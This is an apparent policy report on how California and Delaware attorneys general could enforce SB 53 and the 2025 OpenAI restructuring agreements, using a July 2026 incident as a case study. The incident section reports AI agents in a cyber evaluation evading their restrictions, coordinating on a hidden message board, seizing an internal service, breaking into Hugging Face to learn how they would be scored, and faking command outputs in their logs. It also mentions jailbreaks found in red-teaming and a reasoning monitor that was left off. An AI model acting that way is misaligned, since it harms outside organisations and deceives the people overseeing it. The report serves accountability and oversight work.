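A company can also change the effect of a rule by explaining what it meant. OpenAI explained its rule in the system card on the day of the launch. SB 53 required nothing more if the explanation only clarified the rule, but if it narrowed the rule, OpenAI arguably had to publish a new version of the framework and a justification by about 7 March. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions, but according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the April 2025 text was still unchanged in September 2026. Once the lawyers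 had decided whether the explanation was a material change, a paralegal could check whether OpenAI had published what the law required. OpenAI could reply that the system card was itself public and included the justification.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and also serves as a public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes it as meeting "baseline legal requirements". The Midas Project's case depends on the older Preparedness Framework having been OpenAI's legal framework in February. In the reply that Nolan reports, OpenAI argued about the wording of the Preparedness Framework and did not dispute that it applied. The AG's staff should still confirm which document OpenAI had published under the act by the launch date.

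Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. In its September report, which Calvin of Encode co-signed, it says that four commitments in the Preparedness Framework are missing or weaker in the new document.

The difference most relevant to Codex is in how the frameworks cover internal use. The campaign says the new framework largely covers models deployed externally. The Preparedness Framework also applies to major AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and the disputed cyber safeguards are specifically for internal deployment. If the campaign is right about the new text, a complaint like the Midas Project's would be harder to bring under SB 53 today. The act itself does require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

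OpenAI's older and newer frameworks differ less on outside testing than the campaign suggests. The campaign compares a commitment to work with third parties to the new framework's wording that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". But the older framework promises outside testing only when it is available and "if we deem" that a deployment warrants it. An AG would struggle to enforce either version.

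The campaign also notes that the Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing threats, capabilities and safeguards. Removing the group from the legal document would deprive investigators of a useful paper trail. The group has no veto over OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members, makes all the final decisions and can act without it.

The remaining difference concerns Critical models. The older framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the campaign says the new one lacks this commitment. That would be a serious loss, although OpenAI could have ended the halt just by specifying those safeguards.

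The new framework is broader in other respects. Its main risks include harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons, and loss of control, whereas the Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to other company policies and lists nuclear risks only as a subject for research. The Preparedness Framework also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the new framework uses SB 53's much lower threshold for catastrophe. "Watered-down" is therefore a fair criticism of the procedures and probably of the treatment of internal models, but not of the range of risks.

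OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes. When it published the new framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. This is a reasonable way to organise company policy, but it also means that OpenAI can make a promise only in the Preparedness Framework and break it without risking an SB 53 penalty. The AG would have to use another route, such as suing over a deceptive statement if OpenAI falsely told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework.

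### Enforcing a company's own rules

Even without amendments, a framework can leave the important decisions to the company. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The framework supports that conclusion on the most important point, because OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, can accept any risk that remains after the safeguards. Still, the framework's cyber table uses the word "require", and a company that skipped a required step would be in a weaker position than one that took the step and reached a questionable conclusion.

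It is hard to challenge a company's conclusion that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to produce forbidden material across a whole set of requests. The UK's institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, on the grounds that it could detect and ban people who used them. That may be true, but to argue otherwise in court, an AG would need experts to estimate how many attackers would get through and how much damage they could do before OpenAI caught them.

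A rule with a definite trigger is easier to enforce, but its wording can leave gaps too. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had Critical cyber capability. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the Preparedness Framework still contained no safeguards for that level. OpenAI had paused some of the work on Astra in August and announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, before restarting its largest training run on 28 August. The framework required OpenAI to halt until it had "specified" safeguards, but it is unclear from the framework whether a list in a company announcement is enough.

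The AG could ask a developer to replace such phrases with things an investigator can check, such as a named test, a minimum score and a dated report. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to agree, and a developer that agreed would be easier to sue.

### The attorney general's response

A representative of Bonta's office told Nolan in February that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, the office is not known to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, Not For Private Gain said only that "some have claimed" a violation, and it reported no response from the state.

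The office's silence is not evidence that it was unable to judge the complaint. Investigations are confidential, and the staff may still be working on one, or may have examined the documents and accepted OpenAI's reading. If they closed the matter without announcing it, the public might never find out. The annual report that SB 53 requires from 2027 covers reports from whistleblowers, so it may not mention a complaint from an outside group like the Midas Project.

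## California and Delaware: the agreement on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI than SB 53 gives Bonta today. OpenAI wanted to change its corporate form to raise money more easily, and either office could have sued to stop it. The two offices used that leverage to negotiate about twenty commitments, several of which concern safety. The review took a year. The advisers on record are lawyers and bankers, and neither office is known to have used a technical AI adviser.

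### The year of review

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit arm under its control and capped the returns of investors and employees. Any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, claims that many potential investors declined because of this structure and others invested only on condition that OpenAI change it soon.

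Delaware's AG, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Bonta was also investigating, and The Markup (2025) reported in January that his office had asked OpenAI how it intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

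Outside groups pressed both offices to intervene. In April 2025, more than 50 organizations petitioned Bonta to protect up to $300 billion in charitable assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The Not For Private Gain campaign, which former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped organize, wrote to both attorneys general. On 5 May, after talks with the two offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

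Settling the details took until October. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it. A freelance journalist who followed the restructuring closely called the letter "scorching" in the newsletter Obsolete.

California's agreement is dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%. The restructuring removed the profit caps, and in return the nonprofit got a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years.

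### Whom the offices hired

Jennings's office hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). When Jennings was still looking for a bank, Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that it would help with an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI mentions Bonta's "advisors" but does not name them.

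Bonta's unnamed advisers may have included a computer scientist, and staff in either office may have called one. This seems less likely in Delaware. Jennings's announcement cites the outside counsel and Moelis as evidence of a "rigorous review", and she would have had good reason to mention an AI expert too if her office had consulted one.

Jennings wanted OpenAI's safety mission to take priority over profit, and the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Her outside counsel could advise on control and draft a rule that directors must put safety first, and Moelis could advise on the money. But someone with experience of testing models would have been better placed to tell her whether OpenAI's safety reviews were any good, or how many people a committee would need to supervise them.

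Even the valuation involved a technical question, because the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps was valuable only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which depends on how capable AI becomes. Obsolete describes a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and the old caps send the great majority of that to the nonprofit. In the same scenario, a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant. Banks have no standard way to estimate how likely that outcome is. Outsiders can't check the price either, because as of November 2025 OpenAI had not disclosed the full terms of the warrant or of the caps it replaced, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

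### The safety committee's powers

Clauses 8 to 11 of the California memorandum concern safety decisions, and Delaware's statement has matching paragraphs.

Clause 8 covers a provision in the new company's charter under which directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is stricter than the balancing that Delaware law normally requires of a public benefit corporation. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

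Clause 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit. The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and OpenAI must send that contract promptly to Bonta. The committee's authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant contract language. Without them, the public can't tell which actions need the committee's approval, though Bonta's lawyers should be able to, at least from the contract.

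Under clause 10, the committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The first chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive the safety information the board receives.

Clause 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow it. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice. OpenAI must notify Bonta before any material change to the committee's authority.

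A lawyer could do the document check on these clauses in a day or two by reading the charter, the contract and the lists of directors. A record check would cover questions such as whether Kolter received the papers he was entitled to and whether anyone on the committee argued that a delay would upset investors. To answer them, the office would need minutes, messages and probably interviews.

The four clauses don't require the AG to decide whether the committee was right. Clause 11 lets the committee halt a release but does not specify when it must. If the members approved a dangerous model after an honest discussion of the mission, Bonta would struggle to name a clause they had broken.

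He might still have a case under charity law. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argues that the AGs can intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, fails to require adequate safeguards or halt a dangerous release. Emails could prove the commercial reasons, but proving that the safeguards were inadequate would take a safety judgement. The campaign also wanted the AGs to make the committee record its reasons for important decisions in writing when it makes them, but the memorandum doesn't require this.

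### Meetings and advance notice

Clause 18 requires members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company once a quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set an agenda beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. Jennings's office planned to monitor the company quarterly alongside Bonta's, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*.

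The offices can use these meetings to ask about a model before anything has gone wrong, without issuing a civil investigative demand. But a lawyer who asks whether the cyber tests were adequate will get the company's answer, and may not know what to ask next. Clause 18 doesn't require anybody from the SSC to attend, though a member who also sits on the Mission & Strategy Committee might come in that capacity. As of September 2026, nothing was public about how often the meetings had taken place or what they covered.

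Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that takes away the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or otherwise materially reduces the rights of its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

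A notice that omits any material fact does not count as filed, which should keep OpenAI from starting the 21-day period with a one-page letter. Bonta's staff can check the notices they receive against this requirement, but they would have to watch OpenAI's corporate filings to discover that it had failed to send one.

Releasing a model is not on the list, so OpenAI could launch its most dangerous system without telling either AG beforehand under this clause.

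### Who pays for experts, and for what

Clause 20 lets the AG hire experts or consultants and have the nonprofit reimburse the reasonable cost, but it does not create a fund for technical oversight. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report describes the clause simply as entitling the AG to retain experts at the nonprofit's expense.

The text is narrower. The experts help the AG review major transactions that require 21 days' notice, which are the four kinds of corporate change in clause 19. The reimbursement covers the cost of "reviewing, evaluating, and making the determination", and the only determination this refers to is about such a transaction. The campaign's own 2025 statement correctly said the AGs could use experts to evaluate "these noticed transactions", and it cited a matching paragraph in Delaware.

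If the SSC approved a model and Bonta's staff suspected that the tests were too easy, clause 20 would not cover the cost of repeating them. It also would not cover the cost of having an expert review the committee's minutes or attend a quarterly meeting. The clause apparently does not even apply to a decision to weaken the committee, because OpenAI must report that under clause 11, which has no 21-day period and no provision for experts.

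The clause allows the offices to hire experts other than bankers and lawyers. If another AI developer tried to take control of OpenAI, Bonta could hire a specialist to examine the buyer's safety practices and bill the nonprofit. A stock market listing might also qualify if it changed the rights of the nonprofit's shares. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, so the offices may have a chance to use the clause soon.

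For a model release, Bonta would need another source of money. He can hire whomever he likes with his own budget, but the $250,000 a year his department requested for consultants was for enforcing SB 53. Under clause 20, the money would also come from the nonprofit, the charity whose assets he is supposed to protect, though this is a small drawback for a foundation with a stake worth over $100 billion.

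### Reliance on what OpenAI said

Based on the information and documents OpenAI had given him, Bonta promised in clause 22 not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had left out no material facts. In clause 28, he stated that he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations, which OpenAI asserted were true in all material respects, and that he knew of no facts to the contrary.

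Lawyers often write such clauses to protect the party that has less information, though a critic could read this one as an admission that nobody checked. If OpenAI misled the office about something important, Bonta can argue that his promise no longer binds him, and he keeps all his other rights. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum does not affect other cases, so signing it did not weaken his position under SB 53 or consumer law.

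The protection works only if the office discovers that the information was wrong. It had a good chance of doing so on financial matters, because a bank was examining the same assets for Delaware. Other representations are harder to test. For example, OpenAI promised the SSC an approval right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. To know what that practice had been, the staff would need to see how the committee had handled earlier models and how well its members had understood the test results they were given.

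### Did the offices choose what they could check?

The memorandum contains twenty commitments by OpenAI, not counting clause 20 and the general legal provisions at the end. The table sorts some of the more important ones.

| Clause | Commitment | What the office would examine | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Consider only the mission on safety | The charter, then directors' minutes and messages | Document check, then record check |
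| 9 | Give the SSC an approval right by contract | The contract, then how the company applies it | Document check, then record check |
| 10 | Keep the SSC chair off the company's board, and inform him | Lists of directors, then the papers he received | Document check, then record check |
| 12 | Continue measures to reduce risks to teens and others | Whether the measures exist, then whether they work | Document check, then safety judgement |
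| 14 | Have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | Lists of directors | Document check |
| 15 | Have a majority of independent directors | Directors' jobs and business ties | Record check |
| 17 | Publish a yearly report on progress toward the mission | The report | Document check |
| 19 | Give 21 days' notice of certain corporate changes | The notice and corporate filings | Document check |

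Checking compliance with about half of the twenty clauses takes little more than reading a document, and most of the others require checking records. Only clause 12 directly concerns whether OpenAI's products are safe, and it is so loose that OpenAI could probably comply by continuing any reasonable effort. The memorandum sets no test, score or safety threshold of its own, and it gives the AG no access to the models.

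One would expect this pattern if the offices, advised by lawyers and bankers, picked terms that lawyers and bankers can verify. They could have asked for an outside technical check, since the same restructuring included one for a different purpose. Microsoft's new agreement with OpenAI requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft has a stake in the panel's decision because some of its rights to OpenAI's research depend on it.

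Another possible explanation is charity law. The memorandum's opening paragraphs base Bonta's authority on a California statute under which he supervises charitable trusts, makes sure that charities follow their articles of incorporation, and protects their assets. That authority covers the nonprofit's control of the company and the price it received for its rights, but it does not obviously cover whether a particular model needed another month of testing.

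OpenAI was ready to contest the limits of Bonta's authority. Its lawyers told him in May 2025 that its charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's equity interests. They also declined to discuss the scope of his authority while both sides were cooperating, which left OpenAI free to dispute it in court later. If Bonta had demanded a technical review of every release, he might have had to litigate whether he had the power to require one.

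The requests from OpenAI's critics also fit the legal explanation. In April 2025, petitioners asked Bonta to secure the charity's assets. After the deal, Not For Private Gain's requests included independent directors, staff for the SSC and better public reports. These groups' requests were mostly about money and governance, even though the groups did not have to worry about whether the AG's staff could carry out the checks.

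But charity law reaches further here than it would for a museum, because safety is part of this charity's purpose. The AGs relied on that purpose in their September letter. They could have argued that supervising the nonprofit required an expert's opinion on how well its safety committee worked, and a clause paying for one would have cost their offices nothing. An office short of technical staff had the most to gain from such a clause. Perhaps OpenAI refused it, or perhaps nobody with experience of model testing was in the negotiations to suggest it.

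The offices also did not obtain some terms that lawyers could have checked very easily, such as requirements that the SSC record its reasons for each major decision or send a member to the regular meetings. Clause 15 lets the company's board determine which of its own directors are independent. Obsolete counted four of the eight directors at the time as plausibly not independent: Sam Altman, the chief executive, and three who run businesses that are OpenAI's customers or stand to benefit from its success. If ease of checking had driven the negotiation, the AGs would presumably have insisted on their own definition of independence.

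Bargaining probably explains some of these gaps. OpenAI executives had suggested that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Obsolete cites. Altman, however, said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. The first clause of the memorandum keeps both headquarters in the state, and several of its opening paragraphs praise OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue.

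Charity law and bargaining therefore explain the general shape of the agreement better than a shortage of technical staff does, though the shortage is a more plausible reason for the narrow scope of clause 20.

### The objections and the attorneys general's defense

Many critics thought the AGs should have blocked the deal or demanded a separate charity. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent organization. It pointed to Blue Cross of California, a former nonprofit that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" between the two boards, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

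When the deal closed, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. The other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. They could use that power to remove a director who they think gives the mission too much weight.

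Other objections concern the safety committee. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to supervise a company of thousands without their own full-time staff and consultants. Clause 13 could help, because it requires the company to lend the nonprofit the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. But experts borrowed from OpenAI would be reviewing their own colleagues' work. The campaign also worried about the warrant, from which the nonprofit gains a lot if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. This gives the committee a financial reason to prefer speed, which clause 8 requires its members to ignore.

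The best defense of the AGs' agreement is that the original plan was worse. It would have left the nonprofit with no more control than an ordinary minority shareholder, and the AGs with almost no power over the business. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan, though it still considered it contrary to OpenAI's mission. Jennings said "a long and intensive negotiation" had produced a structure that put safety first. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and both offices can go to court if OpenAI breaks a commitment.

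Jennings also told Delaware Public Media that one of the independent board members would be a safety expert, and that she expected this person to report any problems to her immediately. In effect, the AGs would leave the safety judgement to directors with the right training and step in when those directors reported a problem. This is a sensible plan for an office without technical staff, and it costs almost nothing.

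The agreements require at least two nonprofit directors who are not on the company's board. Delaware Public Media incorrectly reports this as a requirement to add two independent members to the SSC. Kolter, the committee's chair, counts as one of the two directors, and the other doesn't have to join the committee or know anything about AI safety. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who does have a background in AI safety. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, still called this the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors continue to serve on both boards.

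Kolter and Christiano could explain to a lawyer in Delaware why a test is weak, and Jennings is counting on them to call her if there is a problem. But the California memorandum does not require either of them to report anything to an AG, and directors usually have to keep a company's affairs confidential. They would also have to know about the problem. Clause 10 entitles Kolter to the safety information that the company shares with its board, so it does not require managers to tell him about an incident they keep from the board.

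## California and Delaware: OpenAI's safety committee and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents getting around their restrictions as early as May, and they restarted the tests four days before the break-in began. The public doesn't know whether anyone told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the problem in time.

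An attorney general could find that out with a subpoena and a few lawyers. Judging whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests is harder.

### The committee's record

Most of what the public knows about the SSC's work comes from its chair Zico Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by the OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, besides making the two formal requests for a delay, the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also caused delays. Kolter said nobody at the company had pushed back.

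This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But the testimony doesn't specify which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It also concerns models awaiting the committee's final review. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a committee focused on launches might never have discussed it.

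The 2025 agreements cover safety practices in "model development and deployment", which should include internal tests. The unpublished contract determines whether restarting a risky test requires the committee's consent.

The SSC's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to helping them supervise the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, and those it had announced were for grantmaking and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

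The nonprofit planned in March to spend at least $1 billion within a year, so money can't be the obstacle. It may have staff OpenAI hasn't announced, or the company may be lending it people.

### The break-in

Most of the chronology comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report the company published the same day. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, which tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

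On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet a day later. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and copied private code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, is the best outside account of the scale. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It seems the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

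Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It later also paused some training of models intended for release.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, but the technical report says responders had identified it on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the on-call staff never passed on what they had found. This is worth investigating, and the incident tickets from that week would probably show whether the staff passed it on.

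### What an attorney general would ask

| Question | Evidence | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| When did the SSC first hear that agents were reaching the internet? | Committee papers, emails, interviews | Record check |
| Who let the test continue on 27 June, and did they consider telling the SSC? | On-call logs, messages | Record check |
| Did the SSC approve the restart on 7 July, or did anyone ask it to? | Minutes, approval records | Record check |
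| Did anyone argue that a longer stop would delay a launch? | Emails, messages | Record check |
| Did the SSC receive an accurate account of the incident? | Briefings compared with system logs | Record check, with a technologist |
| Were the repairs good enough to justify the restart? | System records, security experts' opinions | Safety judgement |
| Would better monitoring have prevented the break-in? | Tests of the monitoring system on the agents' records | Safety judgement |
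| Are the new safeguards good enough for more capable models? | Tests of the models and safeguards | Safety judgement |

The first three questions come before the technical ones because, if nobody told the SSC about the agents, the committee made no decision for the AG to evaluate. The AG would instead have to ask why the information never reached the committee.

If the committee did know and approved the restart, an AG would have more success challenging its process than the decision itself, because courts usually defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith. Emails and testimony could show how long the members spent on the question, whether they asked for an independent opinion, and whether they knew about the 27 June warning. If they had approved the restart after reading a one-page memo, a lawyer could criticize that without knowing how the software worked.

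Whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate is a matter of technical dispute. OpenAI says the agents got out the second time through a previously unknown vulnerability, which helps its defense because its engineers could not have repaired a flaw they hadn't found. But the agents had taken over the same service only days earlier, and a cautious engineer might have expected them to find another way in. An AG would need a security expert to say what a careful company would have done before restarting.

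OpenAI has already acknowledged that it had a system to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior but did not run it on these evaluations. It estimates that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had deliberately switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, which is reasonable in a cyber test. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, which would not have made the agents any less capable.

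### The work METR did

METR's investigation gives a rough idea of the resources an AG would need for the technical part of an investigation. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They also used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR took no payment from the company.

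Their main sources were the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Even if they averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a lawyer reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one and 65,000 hours for all of them. The eight staff California requested for SB 53 would need about four and a half years to read them full time.

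METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, and warned that their judgment was much worse than a human researcher's. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. The model's safety filters at first interfered with analyzing material about hacking, and OpenAI had to provide access without them. An AG's office with an ordinary subscription would probably run into the same filters. In court, a defense lawyer would ask how reliable the AI readers were.

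The investigators also had to notice that records were missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and METR substantially revised its report. A lawyer who received the 285 transcripts under a subpoena might have assumed the set was complete.

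Some of the records were also false, because agents had faked the output of one or more of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out better fakes that it had missed. Someone checking a company's records normally assumes that the logs are accurate unless an employee has tampered with them, but here the agents under investigation had done some of the tampering.

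METR worked within limits that an AG wouldn't have to accept:

- OpenAI set the dates, and METR's seven questions concerned the models, their instructions and their behavior. None was about what managers or directors knew.
- The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope.
- METR couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly.
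- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and said this concern affected some editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. An organization in that position may not want to testify against OpenAI. METR has since called for deeper inquiries that would let outside experts run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

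### What the offices could afford

California expects to pay experts $500 to $1,000 an hour, so 18 eight-hour days would cost between $72,000 and $144,000. That fits within the $250,000 a year that Bonta's department requested for SB 53 consultants, although it leaves out the work METR did between visits. Adding the $400,000 in computing credits would bring the total to about twice the requested amount.

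OpenAI's own review of its agents is far larger. By late September the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, using some 7,000 specialized chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The department's consultant budget would pay for half a day of that work. No state law office could repeat the review, so an AG has to check how OpenAI conducted it, perhaps by having an expert examine a sample.

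Bonta might now get more money more easily. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that investment in AI has helped turn the state's projected deficit into a surplus of several billion dollars. Delaware is in a weaker position because the only advisers Jennings is known to have hired for OpenAI are lawyers and bankers. The 2025 agreements won't pay for this work in either state because their expert clauses cover only certain corporate transactions.

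But an AG can evaluate the committee without repeating METR's work. METR has already published a detailed account of what the agents did, and the main unknown is who at OpenAI knew about it. Subpoenas and sworn testimony are better suited to that question than anything METR had.

### Compliance with the agreements

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain campaign assessed whether OpenAI was complying with each of its twenty commitments. It rated five as compliant and presumed compliance with eight more because it saw no sign of a breach. It considered three potentially noncompliant and one partly compliant, and could not yet judge the other three.

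There are so many presumptions because OpenAI has published so little. Bonta's staff could settle most of them by asking for a document, such as the SSC's contract or the attendance list from the directors' annual training.

The three potential breaches concern requirements to put the mission first on safety, give the nonprofit enough resources, and have a majority of independent directors. On the first, the campaign argues that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable and avoidable, which raises doubts about whether OpenAI gave safety enough priority. This is a fair reason to investigate but weak proof of a breach. The clause forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and the decisions of 27 June and 7 July may never have reached a director. Even if they did, directors could have decided badly out of ignorance or overconfidence rather than concern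 for shareholders' returns.

The complaint about resources is stronger, because part-time directors very likely need staff to supervise incidents on this scale. An AG could check the complaint by asking for a list of the committee's staff.

OpenAI has not disputed that it made serious mistakes. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that early signals should have prompted a faster response. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation. But OpenAI's August summary does not mention the committee, and the technical report says only that the teams responding to the incident reported to "executive leadership".

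Two of OpenAI's commitments were due around the end of October. It had already met one by appointing Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. The other was the first annual report on progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain found no such report in early September, and it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI published one by the deadline.

The campaign wanted the report to explain what the SSC had learned before the break-in and what staff it had. The agreement only requires the report to show progress toward the mission. OpenAI could probably comply by writing about medical research and charitable grants. The AGs would then have to raise the SSC's role at their regular meetings with the company.

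### What Bonta and Jennings did

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Around 1 October he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks. The announcement, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also asked anyone with information about such incidents to contact the department.

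On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes the SSC. The complaint makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta alleges under the state's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also argues that the testing is a public nuisance because its potential harm outweighs its social value.

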